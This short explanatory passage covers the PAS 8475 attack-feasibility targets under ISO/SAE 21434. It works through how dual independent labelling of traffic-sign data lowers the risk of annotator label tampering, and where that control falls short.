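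PAS 8475, a companion document to ISO/SAE 21434 close to publication in October 2026, would let developers set a target for attack feasibility. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes this target as the rating an attack should have once the controls are in place. Suppose the target for label tampering is low. If two firms label each sign independently and someone examines every disagreement, one dishonest annotator can no longer change a label unnoticed. The window of opportunity becomes difficult, which raises the attack potential total from 14 to 20 and lowers the risk from 4 to 3. The same control would be less effective against an object placed on the street if both firms started from labels made by the same model.
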